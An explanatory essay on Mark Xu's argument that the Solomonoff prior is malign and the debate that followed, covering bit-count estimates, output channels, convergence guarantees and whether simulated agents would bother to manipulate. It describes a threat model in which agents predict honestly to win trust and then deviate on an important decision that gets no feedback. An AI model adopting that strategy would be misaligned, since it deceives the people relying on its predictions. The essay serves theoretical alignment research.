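# Mark Xu's "The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" and the debate after it

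## The Solomonoff prior and the argument Mark Xu set out

The Solomonoff prior, also known as the universal prior, assigns probabilities to strings of symbols before any data come in. Ray Solomonoff introduced it in 1964. It formalizes the preference for simple explanations by giving higher probability to strings that shorter programs can produce. Nobody can compute the prior exactly, so theorists mainly use it as an ideal against which to compare real prediction methods.

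In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this ideal predictor is open to manipulation. Some short programs simulate entire universes. If intelligent beings evolve in one of those universes, they might work out that their behaviour affects someone's predictions elsewhere, and they might change those predictions for their own ends. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restated the argument with worked examples and rough numbers, and most later discussion starts from Xu's version.

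### How the prior assigns probabilities

Start with a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program whatever. Write its programs in 0s and 1s, in a format where no complete program is the beginning of another. The prior probability of a string x is then

P(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits and the sum runs over every program whose output begins with x. To picture this, imagine writing a program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. Any particular 20-bit program comes up with probability 2^(−20), about one in a million, and P(x) is the chance that the program you happen to get will print x before it prints anything else.

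The Solomonoff prior makes predictions by conditioning on the data so far. In Xu's example, the data is the string 0101, and the probabilities for the next bit come from rescaling P(01010) and P(01011) so that they add up to one. An equivalent description, more useful for this debate, is that every program whose output disagrees with the data is discarded, and the remaining programs' predictions for the next bit are combined according to their original weights. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight, and one twenty bits longer has about a millionth.

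Program length depends on the choice of universal machine. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, counts this as one of two well-known problems with the framework, the other being that the prior is not computable. The standard response to the first problem is that any universal machine can imitate any other if you put an interpreter in front of the program, so program lengths on two machines differ by at most a constant, and different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate. But Leike and Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), still describe the choice of machine as a big open question with no answer in sight, and Xu points out that the constant can be large. A universe with a very short description on one machine may need a long one on another, and the simulated agents in Xu's argument exploit this difference.

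The prior is uncomputable because no general procedure can determine whether a program that has run for a million years without printing anything will eventually print 0101. Running time also has no effect on a program's weight. A 100-bit program that needs 10^100 steps before its first output has the same weight as a 100-bit program that produces output immediately. The prior therefore doesn't penalize programs that simulate a universe for billions of years before printing a single bit.

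Solomonoff induction is appealing as an ideal because of its guarantees. When the data come from a deterministic computable process, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the data's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the data. This bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur, so one could fall on the only prediction that somebody acts on.

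### Where the argument came from

"Malign" has a narrow meaning in this literature. Cole Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, takes it to mean that the universal distribution contains adversarial subagents who might attempt acausal attacks, which are attacks on people the attackers have no causal contact with. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, quotes the central passage of Christiano's 2016 post. In it, beings inside a simulated universe look for places in other universes where someone is relying on the universal prior for an important decision, especially places where the version in use gives their own universe a lot of weight. They pick one of these places at random, weighted by its importance to them, and output the sequence of bits they expect an observer there to see.

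Many readers could not follow Christiano's post. About five years later, in a comment on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano conceded that the post was "pretty unclear" and retold the argument as a story. Vlad Mikulik had already written a clarification in 2018 that reduced the argument to one premise and a conclusion. Xu's post followed on 14 October 2020. Xu says that very little of its content is original and claims credit only for fleshing out arguments and constructing examples. It has nonetheless become the usual introduction to the argument. LessWrong's index page for the topic, *Malign Prior Arguments*, credits the argument to Christiano and lists Xu's post first.

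### Roundabout programs

Xu begins with a toy programming language called python^10. It works like ordinary Python, except that the interpreter deletes any letter or digit outside a quoted string unless it appears ten times in a row. To print "Hello, world!" directly, a programmer must write each of the five letters of the print command ten times. The programmer can write a shorter program with exec, a Python command that runs a quoted string as code. Only the letters of exec need to be repeated, and the quoted string can contain an ordinary Python program.

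Using exec saves only one character in this tiny program, 66 against 67. The saving grows quickly in longer programs, because each additional letter takes one character instead of ten. Nearly every shortest program in python^10 therefore uses exec. Suppose that python^10 had some security property that Python lacks. The shortest programs would not have it, because they would really be Python programs run through exec. A search for the shortest program that does a job can therefore find one that works in a way the language's designer never intended.

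In the second example, the task is to predict what a particular person will type next. Xu describes four programs that could do it. The first simulates the person and their immediate surroundings. The second simulates the whole Earth, and the third simulates our entire universe from the beginning of time; both need further instructions for finding the right keyboard. The fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours, and outputs whatever the person types in that simulation.

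A program that simulates everything may well be shorter than one that simulates a part. Because Earth is intricate, its shortest description probably consists of the laws of physics, the initial state of the universe and Earth's location. The instruction to pick out the typing is long. A physical simulation contains particles or fields, with no label on the ones that make up a keyboard, and Xu expects the procedure for finding them to be very complicated. If another universe has simpler laws than ours, and its inhabitants have already located the typist, then the last program could be the shortest of the four. The other universe would serve the same function as exec, and its inhabitants would control some of the prediction.

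### The premises

Laid out in order, the argument needs five things to be true.

1. Some short programs simulate universes with lawful physics. Xu's standard example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, where a simple rule about live neighbours settles the next state of every cell.
2. Some of these universes give rise to consequentialists, meaning agents with preferences about outcomes who act to bring them about. Evolution is a simple enough regularity that Xu expects it in many universes. Since influence is useful for almost any goal, the agents who do appear will tend to control more of their universe as time passes.
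3. These agents learn that their behaviour affects the prior. They find that their physics is simple and infer that a short program simulates it.
4. They have reason to influence the prior, because people in other universes may be using it to make decisions the agents care about.
5. They can exert this influence at a low cost in bits.

To illustrate the third premise, Xu describes a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. Humans could control what this program prints by moving iron, but the program is so long that it has hardly any weight in the prior, so controlling it would be pointless. The output channel is the part of a program that picks out which features of the simulated universe to read off as bits. Sensible agents would look for the output channels that take the fewest bits to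 describe. In the Game of Life, Xu suggests, they might concentrate on cells near the initial live pattern. Whether agents could control such simple channels is a separate dispute.

In reply to a commenter, Xu says the agents only need to realize that their universe is computable, not believe that they live in a simulation. In Christiano's retelling, a very old civilization discovers that its physics fits a Turing machine with perhaps 22 states. It has already studied which models of computation other civilizations invent, and it takes this fit as a hint that it may exist inside someone's calculation of a universal prior.

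Xu illustrates the fourth premise with an admittedly contrived example, the decision of which program to write and run next. Agents who could influence that choice might get themselves written into our universe. Another unusual case is a desperate humanity that uses the prior to construct the goals of a system that will control the entire future. One commenter pointed out that a person using the prior to check a random number generator has little to fear, since it is hard to see why anyone in another universe would want to bias the result. Asked when the argument would matter, Xu named decisions that allocate substantial resources. The argument therefore does not apply to most conceivable uses of the prior.

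The argument also doesn't require most simulated civilizations to behave this way. Xu describes it as closer to an existence claim than to a claim about all cases. One simple universe with interested inhabitants would be enough, and it has to be simple only relative to the other programs that predict equally well. The numbers depend heavily on that last condition.

### Accuracy first, deviation later

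One of the first commenters asked how the agents could both predict and manipulate, since the two seem opposed. They do them at different times. Conditioning eliminates a program at its first wrong bit, so agents who started by broadcasting their demands would immediately lose all their influence. To influence the decision, they must first reproduce exactly everything the decision-maker has observed by then, and depart from the truth only when doing so benefits them.

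Xu labels one objection to this "Malign implies complex". A program that predicts the first N bits correctly and then turns malign seems to contain everything in a benign program for the same data, plus an instruction to switch at N. It must therefore be longer, so the prior will give it less weight than the benign program.

Xu replies that the program needs no instruction to switch. It contains the laws of a universe, a starting state and an output channel. The agents who evolve in that universe then adopt a strategy of predicting well until the right moment, so as to earn trust before they switch. Because their strategy follows from the universe's physics, it adds nothing to the program's length.

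This seems to answer the objection in that form, but it shows only that the *turn* adds no description length once the agents exist and are already tracking the right data. The agents themselves still add to the description length, and so does their singling out this stream of observations from all the others they might have tried to predict.

### Xu's numbers

Xu tries to put figures on these costs. They are worth setting out together, partly because so few of them are measurements.

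| Quantity | Xu's figure | In bits | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | about 4 bytes | 32 | Shortest known program, adjusted by a friend's estimate |
| Starting state that leads to intelligent life | 8 bytes | 64 | Guess |
| Rule for sampling a cell | no more than 2 bytes | 16 | Guess |
| Whole universe of consequentialists | "maybe 16 bytes", widened to 10–1,000 | 80–8,000 | Rough sum with a margin |
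| Information in the data | at least a million bytes | 8 million | Guess |
| Anthropic update | a factor of a million to a billion | 20–30 | Guess |
| Further factor for important decisions | 1,000 | 10 | Guess |

The first row comes from code golf, in which programmers compete to write the shortest program for a task. Xu gives lengths of 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes for the Game of Life, depending on the language. A friend of Xu's who plays code golf judged that the 6-byte program holds closer to 4 bytes of information, and a reader reported that the link for it led to a program of apparently 32 bytes. Xu takes the smallest length because agents can concentrate on people whose universal machine happens to make the agents' universe short. Even so, the gap between 6 and 96 bytes is 720 bits, far more than any saving in the lower part of the table.

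For the starting state, Xu notes that the smallest pattern known to grow forever needs 10 cells, and that HighLife, a variant of the Game of Life, has a self-replicating pattern of 12. Xu then supposes that an 8-by-8 block of cells could hold a pattern that eventually leads to intelligent life, though neither example does anything close to thinking and Xu disclaims expertise. The sampling rule is "read this cell every so many ticks", where the interval is an enormous but easily described number. The three parts add up to 14 bytes, which Xu rounds to 16 before widening the range.

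The anthropic update is the advantage simulated agents gain by predicting only the sequences that matter to them. No predictor can do better than the Solomonoff prior across all possible sequences, so the agents cannot predict well everywhere. But they gain nothing by predicting a lifeless universe, one where nobody uses the prior, or one where people use a version that gives the agents' own universe negligible weight. If they ignore these and keep only one sequence in a million, each remaining sequence gets a million times the share of predictive effort it would otherwise have had, which is worth about 20 bits. Keeping one in a billion gives about 30 bits. Xu says only that this range "seems reasonable". In Christiano's story, similarly, perhaps one civilization in a million uses something equivalent to Turing machines. Xu then supposes that one decision in a thousand is important enough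 to fight over, which adds about 10 bits. Together the two factors give 30 to 40 bits.

The intended program, which produces the data by simulating our universe and reading off our camera, lacks this advantage because it needs extra bits to specify "a place where someone is about to make an important decision with this version of the prior." The agents work out that description by thinking about what they want, so their program doesn't need those bits.

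An addendum to Xu's post suggests that people could remove the advantage by letting very detailed historical accidents determine which universal machine they use. Agents who could not feasibly simulate that history would not know which version of the prior to target, so no particular civilization would get the large anthropic update. Xu says this requires that precise histories be hard to simulate in every relevant universe and that agents in different universes be unable to coordinate.

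### What a malign program has to beat

Xu reasons that data revealing an important decision, made with the prior on a particular universal machine, must contain at least a megabyte of information, so any program that fits the data must be at least that long. Specifying a universe of consequentialists takes at most a thousand of those bytes. That leaves nearly a million to specify further properties of the universe that would make its inhabitants want to influence that decision. Xu admits to "some cart-horse issues" in this passage.

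A commenter objected that the argument compares malign programs with the raw data, when they compete with the true explanation of the data, which specifies our universe and where in it to find the observations. In an orderly universe, that explanation is much shorter than the observations, which is the reason for using Solomonoff induction. The commenter saw two ways for the agents to make up for the bits needed to specify their own universe. They might find important data without using bits to specify its location, or they might value our universe so highly that they need few bits to single it out. The commenter thought this second route would amount to an argument that we live in a simulation.

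Mikulik's earlier formulation includes the comparison the commenter asked for. Its premise is that, for some strings, specifying a program containing a reasoner who decides to predict the string takes fewer bits than specifying the intended program, which Mikulik calls the string's "intended generator". If so, programs containing reasoners account for most of the string's probability. Mikulik also distinguished a weak conclusion from a strong one. The weak conclusion is that reasoners make some strings more probable than they would otherwise be, perhaps strings that were very improbable to begin with. The strong conclusion is that a false continuation of a camera's signal becomes about as probable as the true one. Only the strong conclusion matters to someone who relies on the camera, and it requires the malign program's length to be within a few bits of the intended program's.

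Xu replied to the commenter that the megabyte was meant as the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, so it already allows for compression. Xu also didn't see much sense in the idea of a competition with true explanations, and likened it to making the exec version of "Hello, world!" compete against the print version.

Neither answer meets the objection. If the shortest program for the data is a megabyte long, the intended program and the malign one both have to supply that megabyte, so the malign program has no more spare room than the intended one. The two versions of "Hello, world!" in the analogy do compete, since the exec version matters in python^10 only because it is one character shorter than the direct version. Xu concedes the commenter's standard by remarking that the universe need be simple only relative to equally good predictors.

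Let W be the length of the intended program, including its instructions for finding the camera, and let A be the number of bits needed to specify the agents' universe and its output channel. Suppose the agents divide their effort among possible targets as the prior would, except that they save u bits by ignoring targets that are no use to them. Picking out our camera's data then takes them W − u bits, so the malign program's total length is A + W − u. W cancels when we compare the two programs, however large it is, and the malign program is shorter only if u is larger than A. Another commenter reached much the same conclusion, that the comparison comes down to the anthropic update against the bits needed for the agents' universe and output channel. With Xu's figures, u is 30 to 40 bits and A is at least 80, so the malign program is at least 40 bits longer and gets at most about a trillionth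 of the intended program's weight.

This doesn't refute the argument, because Xu's u is incomplete. Xu also observes that many programs simulate no universe, many universes have no observers, and some observers never develop the Solomonoff prior. Agents can skip all of those too, but Xu never converts these savings into bits. There may be a larger saving inside our universe, where a program could read its output from an immense number of places, very few of which are cameras that feed an important decision. If the fraction were one in a quadrillion, ignoring the rest would save the agents another 50 bits. That would put them ahead if their universe took the fewest bits in Xu's range, but it wouldn't be nearly enough if it took the most. The commenter had granted that the true explanation carries a penalty because nobody can read our observations directly off the program for our universe,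 however simple that program is. Xu's estimates don't include the size of that penalty, and they allow only two bytes for the channel through which the agents would have to communicate.

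## The cost of controlling a program's output

Xu allows two bytes for the output channel in his calculation, and much of the later dispute is about whether the true number could be anywhere near that low. The malign program has to be shorter in total than the intended one, so a very simple universe doesn't help the agents if controlling its output takes more bits than its simplicity saves.

### Early cells and fast cells

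*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers two objections on this point. The first is "inaccessible channels". Most of our universe lies outside humanity's light-cone, the region that we could affect with signals travelling at the speed of light. If most of the simple ways to read bits from our universe refer to places outside it, humans can control only channels with long descriptions. The Game of Life has a similar problem with time. A very simple rule would read one cell from the first tick onward, but intelligent life appears much later, after the rule has already produced a long string that nobody controlled. That string will almost certainly disagree with the data, which eliminates the program.

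Xu answers with Christiano's point that the intended program has the same problem. A program that predicts your typing by simulating our universe has to start reading at a particular time long after the Big Bang, and from a particular keyboard, which is a complicated way to sample a universe. Xu adds that some large numbers have short descriptions, so specifying a very late time step needn't take many more bits than specifying step zero.

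The agents may have an advantage in specifying a starting time. Only special large numbers, such as 10^100, have short descriptions, and the agents can wait for a time that has one. The camera's owner did not switch it on at such a time. Picking out one second from the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang takes about 59 bits, unless the program has a shorter way of recognizing the moment. In a discussion of Mikulik's version of the argument, a commenter suggested that the agents could instead use a channel that stays silent until a short, unusual pattern appears at a certain place. They could then think for as long as they liked before producing the pattern.

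The second objection, "speedy channels", is that agents may be unable to control an output channel quickly enough. Some simple rules read a cell at every tick. Agents in the Game of Life could perhaps simulate Earth, but not fast enough to set a cell to the right value at each tick as the simulation runs. Xu replies that they could finish the simulation first and broadcast the stored predictions later. Even that may be impossible, because a machine that sets a cell at will on every tick may be physically impossible in their universe. The agents would then use the simplest channel that they could control. They might not have to give up much territory for it, because weight falls exponentially with description length, so a few small regions could account for most of the available influence.

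These replies mostly show that both programs have an awkward channel. The malign program needs a channel much less awkward than the camera because, as an early critic of Christiano pointed out, the directions to the camera account for nearly all of the intended program's complexity. Christiano expects the agents to have such a channel because they can look for the one with the shortest description, whereas the people who built the camera knew nothing about the program that might be simulating them.

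### Guessing at an invisible output

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2021 response to Christiano that agents can't choose a channel because they cannot learn how their universe's output works.

Cohen uses a Turing machine with several tapes. It reads random bits from an input tape, calculates on work tapes, and prints results on an output tape. The simulated universe exists on the work tapes. The machine never reads the output tape, so nothing printed there affects the universe's inhabitants. By experiment, they can learn the rules for the work tapes, which are their physics, but not which events in their world cause the machine to print.

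General reasoning about simplicity doesn't help them much either. For every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, another of equal weight prints a 0 in the same situation. On Cohen's machines, reporting a cell's value directly is no simpler than reporting its opposite, though Xu had supposed it was.

Cohen quantifies this ignorance using a machine with ten internal states, two work tapes and an input tape. At each step, the machine is in one of ten states and reads a 0 or a 1 from each of the three tapes, which makes 80 possible situations. In each situation it can print 0, print 1 or print nothing, so there are 3^80 possible sets of output instructions, and specifying one takes about 127 bits. Even if the inhabitants know everything else about the machine, they have to guess these instructions, however intelligent they are. They might build an enormous beacon that keeps putting the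 machine into state 7 because that state matters a great deal to their physics, but this gives them no reason to think state 7 has anything to do with printing.

The inhabitants' one clue is that they exist. If somebody runs these programs and stops each one at its first wrong prediction, a universe that is still running has so far matched some data stream in a world with computers. Cohen thought this counts against simple channels. A much shorter program could reproduce the output of one conspicuous cell, so a universe with a lot of weight probably prints something that depends on the complicated parts of its inhabitants' society. To influence that output, they would have to change things they value.

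Cohen also argued that a program may be able to get the agents' supposed advantage in fewer bits without them. Christiano could describe the anthropic update, which saves bits by predicting only data that feed important decisions, in a blog post, so a program simple enough to write down could make the same update directly. It would sample machines according to the prior, keep those that resemble worlds where someone uses the prior to decide something, and print their output. No agents would be involved, so there would be no later deviation. Christiano had considered such a program in his 2016 post and argued that describing a prior within itself takes far more bits than describing a simple universe. Cohen answered that the agents' universe has the same overhead, because any universe that supports advanced agents must also support general computation. Cohen saw no reason why life should arise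 from simple rules more readily than computation does.

### The camera is an unlikely channel too

Christiano replied that none of Cohen's 3^80 sets of instructions would read the bits from a camera, because the machine would need many more states to do that. He argued that the comparison should start with a fixed physics and consider all the ways of extending the machine so that it prints something. Most extensions print garbage. A tiny fraction print the data from one particular camera on Earth, and another tiny fraction print something that an advanced civilization could control, such as a record of the highest-energy events in the universe or the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter. Christiano expects the second fraction to be much larger than the first.

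Christiano illustrated this by supposing that our physics is the Game of Life. The camera's data would then be a pattern of magnetization on a hard drive moving rapidly across the grid, and reading it would require a lot of machinery. Agents who understood their physics could write the same data in a form far easier to pick out, and could put copies in many places. Christiano challenged Cohen to describe any rule for reading the camera that had no simpler counterpart for reading bits under the agents' control. He acknowledged that the camera has two advantages, but dismissed both as "tiny potatoes". It comes earlier in history, and its world contains fewer other things that a program searching for interesting structure might pick out instead.

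The agents can also try several guesses at once by writing to many channels, and a wrong guess only wastes effort. Suppose they send the data as a stream of photons, with one frequency for 1 and another for 0. If the machine reads the frequencies the other way round, it prints the data with every bit flipped and is ruled out long before the important prediction. The two possible readings halve the weight behind the agents' plan, a penalty of one bit, but Christiano noted that the same ambiguity halves the weight of the intended program.

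Cohen withdrew the claim that the agents are in a state of maximum uncertainty. If the agents write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in their world, the output becomes slightly more likely to contain that string. Cohen still thought this kind of control was extremely imprecise.

They also disagreed about civilizations with little interest in the project. Christiano suggested that such a civilization could make the attempt with a probability of only 1%. This would cut the attempt's weight by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits, and cut the resources the civilization expects to use by the same factor. Cohen objected that the expected benefit falls too. If a $100 pair of shoes isn't worth the price, a 1% chance of buying them at that price isn't worth taking either. Christiano replied that influence isn't proportional to weight. If the agents' programs have 1,000 times the weight of the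 intended program, the agents control 99.9% of the prediction, and halving their programs' weight leaves them with 99.8%. Even after a hundredfold cut they would control about 91%. That seems right, but the argument works only if the agents' programs already far outweigh the intended one, which is the point in dispute.

Late in the exchange, Cohen gave numerical estimates for the two routes to the anthropic update. They were ranges that Cohen thought had a 50% chance of containing the estimate after another hour of thought.

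| Component | Cohen's estimate (bits) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The machine has not yet begun to print | 18 | 10–30 |
| Agents guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important data streams | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deviate later | 5 | 1–12 |
| Direct program, without agents | 30 | 18–100 |

The five estimates for the agents' route add up to 96 bits, against 30 for the direct program. If those figures were right, the direct program would have 2^66 times as much weight and the malign programs wouldn't matter. But the third row is already far below 127, and Cohen lowered it again, to 25, after Christiano proposed a different kind of malign program, which searches many universes for any pattern that agents would build to send a message, and prints the message. This program replaces the first three rows of the table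 and makes much of the fourth unnecessary.

The disagreement was now about two searches, one for messages that agents have built and one for predictions that somebody would want to influence. Christiano found it hard to imagine a version of the second search without a simpler version of the first. Cohen's preliminary guess was that the two were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. He asked why Christiano expected a bigger gap, and the thread ends there. Even an 8-bit gap is a factor of 256, which would let one kind of program dominate the other. Both estimates rest on intuition, since nobody has tried to write either program.

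### An invented example

The following figures are invented and show only how sensitive the result is. The last column uses Cohen's original 127 bits for the channel.

| Bits needed for | Intended program | Malign program, cheap channel | Malign program, 127-bit channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The universe | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| The camera's location, or the agents' channel | 50 | 60 | 127 |
| Agents who try | none | 7 | 7 |
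| Spreading over targets | none | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 250 | 227 | 294 |

With the 60-bit channel, the malign program is 23 bits shorter than the intended one and has 2^23 (about eight million) times as much weight. With the 127-bit channel, the malign program is 44 bits longer, and the intended program has 2^44 (about 18 trillion) times as much weight. The two programs would have equal weight if the channel took 83 bits.

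The 40 bits for spreading over targets mean that the agents divide their effort among 2^40 (about a trillion) data streams, including our camera's. Christiano suggested this way of counting to Cohen. It gives the same result as the calculation with W and u in the previous section, but it uses one small number, the logarithm of the number of predictions the agents want to influence, instead of the difference between two very large numbers.

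Some of the invented figures probably favour the intended program. Fifty bits is very little for a camera's location if the starting second alone takes 59. The last column adds the 127 bits only to the malign program, although the intended program also needs output instructions on Cohen's machines. On the other hand, nothing supports the assumption that the agents' universe is 80 bits simpler than ours, or that a trillion targets would satisfy them. All of these numbers depend on the universal machine, and nobody has measured the constants that determine the outcome.

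### What the convergence guarantee rules out

In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, pointed out that Solomonoff induction is guaranteed to make only a limited number of errors, whatever the malign programs do. Wentworth made this argument without counting the bits in any channel.

The reasoning behind the guarantee is short. Suppose the intended program is K bits long and prints the true data forever. The prior then gives the true data a probability of at least 2^(−K), however long the data become. That probability is also the product of the probabilities that the prior gave to each true bit in turn. Taking logarithms,

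Σ −log₂ P(next true bit | data so far) ≤ K

where the sum runs over the whole sequence. Each time the prior gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, it uses up at least one bit of this allowance. If K is 250, it can make at most 250 such mistakes, ever. Confident mistakes use up the allowance faster. In the first version of the invented example, a deviation by the malign program leaves the true bit with a probability of about 2^(−23), so the allowance has room for ten deviations of that size.

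Wentworth concludes that agents in the prior can't have long-term influence in any computable world. Training the predictor on enough data before using it must eliminate the problem, although nobody can compute how much data is enough.

The guarantee covers only data that some program could generate, and Wentworth thinks the real problem lies outside that limit. Solomonoff induction is itself uncomputable, so the guarantee fails in a world that contains a second Solomonoff predictor or reacts to the first one's output. For example, you could use a copy of the predictor to find out what the original will predict, then make the opposite happen every time. AIXI, an idealized agent that uses Solomonoff induction to choose actions for reward, is a less contrived case, because its future data depend on its own actions. Real predictions also affect the world, so Wentworth expects the problem to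 carry over to realistic uses. But on this account the problem arises only in certain environments, and a better theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict should remove it. Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* finds a related flaw, that Solomonoff induction doesn't expect to be running on a computer in the world it predicts. Wyeth thinks this lends the malign argument some credence but still has many reservations about it.

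Christiano answered that the agents can do without long-term influence if they can recognize an important decision on which the predictor gets no feedback. They can then predict honestly everywhere else and deviate only on that decision. Christiano agreed that the malign programs wouldn't matter if people got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe.

The inequality allows this. With at most 250 mistakes in a million predictions, a prediction picked at random is almost certainly sound, but the agents choose which predictions to get wrong. More data doesn't weaken a malign program that has made no mistakes yet. Its lead of 2^23 is the same after a billion correct predictions as after ten. The guarantee doesn't apply to predictions whose true outcomes never enter the data.

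Wentworth liked the emphasis on feedback but didn't think catastrophes were central. He thought it mattered more whether people can tell which decision is correct in every class of cases that the agents could recognize. If people can, they can put such cases into the training data and eliminate the malign programs in advance. Christiano replied that people would also have to find those cases beforehand. If mistakes are catastrophic, the first case they fail to anticipate could be fatal, even if they would have known the right answer if asked.

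## Whether simulated agents would try, and whether they could aim

The bit counts so far assume that the agents' cooperation adds very few bits, only 7 in the invented example, and that the agents know what to write in their channel. Critics have questioned both assumptions, and the second is harder to defend.

### Whether the attempt would pay

The prior doesn't penalize a program for its running time, but computation is limited for the agents inside the program. They need a lot of it to find the prior's users and predict their data. A critic of Christiano suggested in 2018 that the agents might prefer to use it for something they value directly, such as simulating happy copies of themselves.

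Xu replies that the amount of computation needed is roughly fixed, because the agents do the calculation once and can then use it to influence many universes. A civilization with a great deal of computing power might also find simpler universes easy to predict. But Xu admits that the agents could need much more computation if they have to reproduce somebody's history in exact detail. Christiano thought this was the hardest part. If only an exact simulation predicts our data well, and the agents lack the computing power to run one, the true prior may be harmless once it has been conditioned on that data. But a rough simulation could still fool an AI that only estimates the prior's predictions, since the AI can't tell an exact history from a rough one any better than the simulators can.

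Another commenter asked Xu why anyone would care about a universe they can't visit. Compared with sending malaria nets to another country, nudging a probability distribution that somebody elsewhere might consult is a very indirect way to help or harm anyone. Xu saw no fundamental difference between direct and indirect influence except in expected value. Other universes are low on Xu's own list of priorities, but beings who already control most of their universe should get around to most of their priorities. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth suspects that caring about the multiverse is a philosophical mistake. If so, the argument has a problem, because it relies on civilizations that have had a very long time to notice mistakes like this one.

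Mikulik doubted that the agents would have anyone to target, because hardly anybody would use the prior in its true form. Agents who realize this have little reason to put much effort into manipulating it. The exceptions Mikulik could think of were an AI that reasons about the prior abstractly and naively, and civilizations that make the attempt by mistake. A commenter on Xu's post roughly estimated the limit of the brute-force method. If every atom in our universe took only the shortest physically meaningful time to test each program, and kept going until the heat death, the atoms would get through about 10^250 programs. That would cover only programs up to about 800 bits long, and testing a program that simulates a universe would take far longer than the estimate assumes.

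A shortage of users would also help the agents in one respect. In the invented example, they incur a 40-bit penalty for spreading their effort over a trillion data streams. If only a million streams were worth influencing, the penalty would fall to 20 bits, and the attack on each stream would have a million times the weight, provided that any agents still thought it worth attempting.

### Rivals with other goals

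Suppose many civilizations do try. Their goals differ, so a civilization that pushes a decision one way can expect another to push it the opposite way. If they all foresee a stalemate, none has a reason to start.

Xu thinks a stalemate is unlikely because weight falls exponentially with program length. For any version of the prior, one simple universe may outweigh all its rivals, and civilizations with different values will often care about different decisions anyway. If civilizations in 100 equally simple universes wanted to influence the same decision, each could act with 1% probability and get about a hundredth of the influence on average. This is somewhat wasteful, because when they randomize independently, nobody acts 37% of the time and two or more collide 26% of the time. They would do better with a bargain, but since they can't exchange messages, each would have to work it out by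 reasoning about what the others would accept. Christiano expects them to settle on compromise values this way, but calls that a minority view.

Christiano also had a reply that doesn't rely on bargaining. When few civilizations manipulate the prior, each gets a lot of influence, so more will join. They stop joining when the influence they can expect is worth no more than the resources needed to try, and Christiano argued that manipulators would by then account for most of the weight. Whether they would depends on how much control of a decision is worth relative to those resources. Suppose that every manipulator's program has the same weight as the intended program. If control is worth 1,000 times the resources, civilizations join until there are 999 of them, and the intended program has 0.1% of the weight. If control is worth only twice the resources, one civilization joins and the intended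 program keeps half the weight.

A stalemate among manipulators wouldn't necessarily protect the prior's user, because opposing false predictions don't average out to the true one. Mikulik pointed out that some manipulators would want the true continuation to win. But even if it did, the prediction would result from their contest and no longer carry meaningful information about the user's universe.

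Charlie Steiner, reviewing Xu's post, complained that verbal arguments like these make it hard to tell how many universes full of manipulators there are among programs below a certain length, and how many people who use the prior to make decisions. Steiner wanted at least an attempt at numerical estimates, and noted that none of the counterarguments Xu had anticipated dealt with the question. People who use the prior need universes that permit enormous computations, so they might even live in the same program as the manipulators.

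### If nobody trusts the prior

Xu also describes how the problem might solve itself. Our reasoning is evidence about how civilizations elsewhere reason, so if we conclude that the prior is malign and refuse to base decisions on it, others will probably do the same. There would then be nobody to manipulate and no reason to try.

This outcome is unstable if each civilization takes the others' choices as given. Once nobody manipulates the prior, it is safe to use, and once enough people use it, manipulation becomes worthwhile again. The outcome lasts only if civilizations treat their own choices as evidence of what similar civilizations will choose. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) provides a formal setting for this kind of reasoning. Its agents predict their own actions together with the rest of the universe, starting from a prior that favours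 short programs. A universe of similar agents has a shorter description than a universe of dissimilar ones, so the agents learn to expect that others like them will behave as they do. Two identical copies playing a prisoner's dilemma can therefore cooperate, because each treats its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate.

In a 2024 discussion of the malign prior, nostalgebraist used similar reasoning to reach a happier version of Xu's outcome. If manipulators and victims are all trying to work out which program they live in, a civilization that decides to manipulate others is in effect deciding that others will manipulate it. They would all be better off if none of them manipulated the prior, because everyone could then use it safely. The other participant had expected everyone to avoid using the prior, but accepted the point.

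Both versions require users and manipulators to think alike. Xu's example of an exception is a universe with so much computing power that people can base decisions on a close approximation of the prior as soon as they discover it, perhaps before they have thought about manipulation. Agents who took over such a universe could use it to manipulate others, and Xu didn't know whether this effect would keep growing or amount to nothing.

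### What agents inside a program can study

These doubts don't weaken Xu's argument much, because it requires only one unusual civilization in a simple enough universe. In August 2024, nostalgebraist raised an objection that applies to every civilization inside a program.

Xu's agents search for universes where somebody uses the prior. But the prior is uncomputable, so nobody in a computable universe can use it. Perhaps somebody in an uncomputable universe could, but agents inside a program can't simulate such a universe, so they can study only computable ones, where people use some computable substitute.

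The agents' behaviour affects the prior, because their program is one of the terms in the sum, but they cannot study how anyone uses the prior. They can study the substitute, though their behaviour may have no effect on it. People adopt a substitute because it is useful, and a useful method has to give an answer in reasonable time, so it will tend to favour fast programs. A program that simulates billions of years of galaxies before its first output is extremely slow.

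Suppose the substitute does run their program. To see what their output achieves, the agents have to simulate a universe where someone uses the substitute. That substitute runs a copy of the agents' universe, which contains another copy of the simulation. Each level spends time on irrelevant galaxies and on other programs, so the copy falls behind the original. If it runs a million times slower, then after ten billion years the agents have seen only the copy's first ten thousand years. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when the user reads the output, that moment is in the agents' distant past. Nostalgebraist conceded that they could guess that a channel the user has read once will be used again. Deciding what to write in it would be much harder, since they would have to forecast events in another universe over an immense stretch of time.

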